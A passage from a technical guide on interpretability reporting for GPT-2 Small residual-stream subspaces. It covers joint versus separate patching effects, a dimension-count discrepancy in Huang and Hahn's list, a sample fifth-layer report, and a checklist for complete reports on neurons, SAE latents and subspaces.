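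But effects measured one at a time can also mislead. In a joint test from the same study, removing many latents' contributions together raised the loss by 5.652 nats. Removing only the parts along the direction of greatest variance raised it by 4.433 nats, and removing only the parts at right angles to it raised the loss by 1.982 nats. Removing one latent's share of a common direction may therefore have little effect even when removing the whole direction has a large one, so an analyst should patch all unlabeled subspaces together as well as separately.

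The dimension counts also need checking. In the written list for the tenth layer, Huang and Hahn's dimensions add up to 736 instead of 768. The list gives the subspace for syntactic role 32 dimensions, but their table of patching effects gives it 64, which brings the total to 768. Using the wrong total would change the unlabeled share only from 16.7% to 17.4%, but 32 dimensions is the size of a whole unlabeled subspace, so a similar gap in another analysis could mean that one was left out.

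A short report on the fifth layer could read as follows:

NDM divided the residual stream of GPT-2 Small after the fifth layer into 11 subspaces. It used activations from MiniPile, a minimum subspace size of 32 dimensions, and a merge threshold of 0.04. Nine subspaces, covering 704 of the 768 dimensions, have labels based on their preimages, though some labels apply only under certain conditions. Subspaces 9 and 10, which cover the other 64 dimensions (8.3%), have no label. In subspace 9, activations differ mainly in length, which is small in the middle of split words and reaches about 2,000 at end-of-text tokens. The only patching test at this layer changed the previous token, and the two unlabeled subspaces accounted for less than 2% of the summed effects. Their share of the variance and their effect on general text are unknown.

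The last sentence of this example matters as much as the percentages, because a test about the previous token can't show that the two subspaces are unimportant. The matrices Huang and Hahn released would let an analyst fill in both missing numbers.

### What a complete report should state

Reports on neurons, SAE latents and subspaces need different details, but a reader should be able to find the following in any of them:

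1. The model, layer and point of measurement, the text used, and the settings of the method. For a division into subspaces, the dimensions should add up to the width of the residual stream.
2. The status of every unit or group of units: labeled, labeled under stated conditions, examined without success, or not examined. If the report gives examples, it should say whether the analyst picked them or drew them at random.
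3. The unlabeled part's share of the dimensions and the variance, with and without first tokens and end-of-text tokens.
4. The increase in loss on varied text when the analyst replaces the unlabeled part with values from other tokens, both one unit at a time and all together. Results from a single task should carry the name of that task.
5. For an SAE, the size of the error, how much of it is linear, and which kinds of text have the largest errors. A circuit needs its faithfulness with and without error nodes.
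6. Every unit left out by hand, with the reason, and the total score of the units below any cutoff.
7. The rank of any dense path or skip connection, and the effect of removing what it carries.
8. For an audit, a comparison of detectors trained on the labeled part, the unlabeled part and the full activation, using known examples of the behavior in question. If the unlabeled part does better than the labeled part, the audit can't rely on the labels alone.
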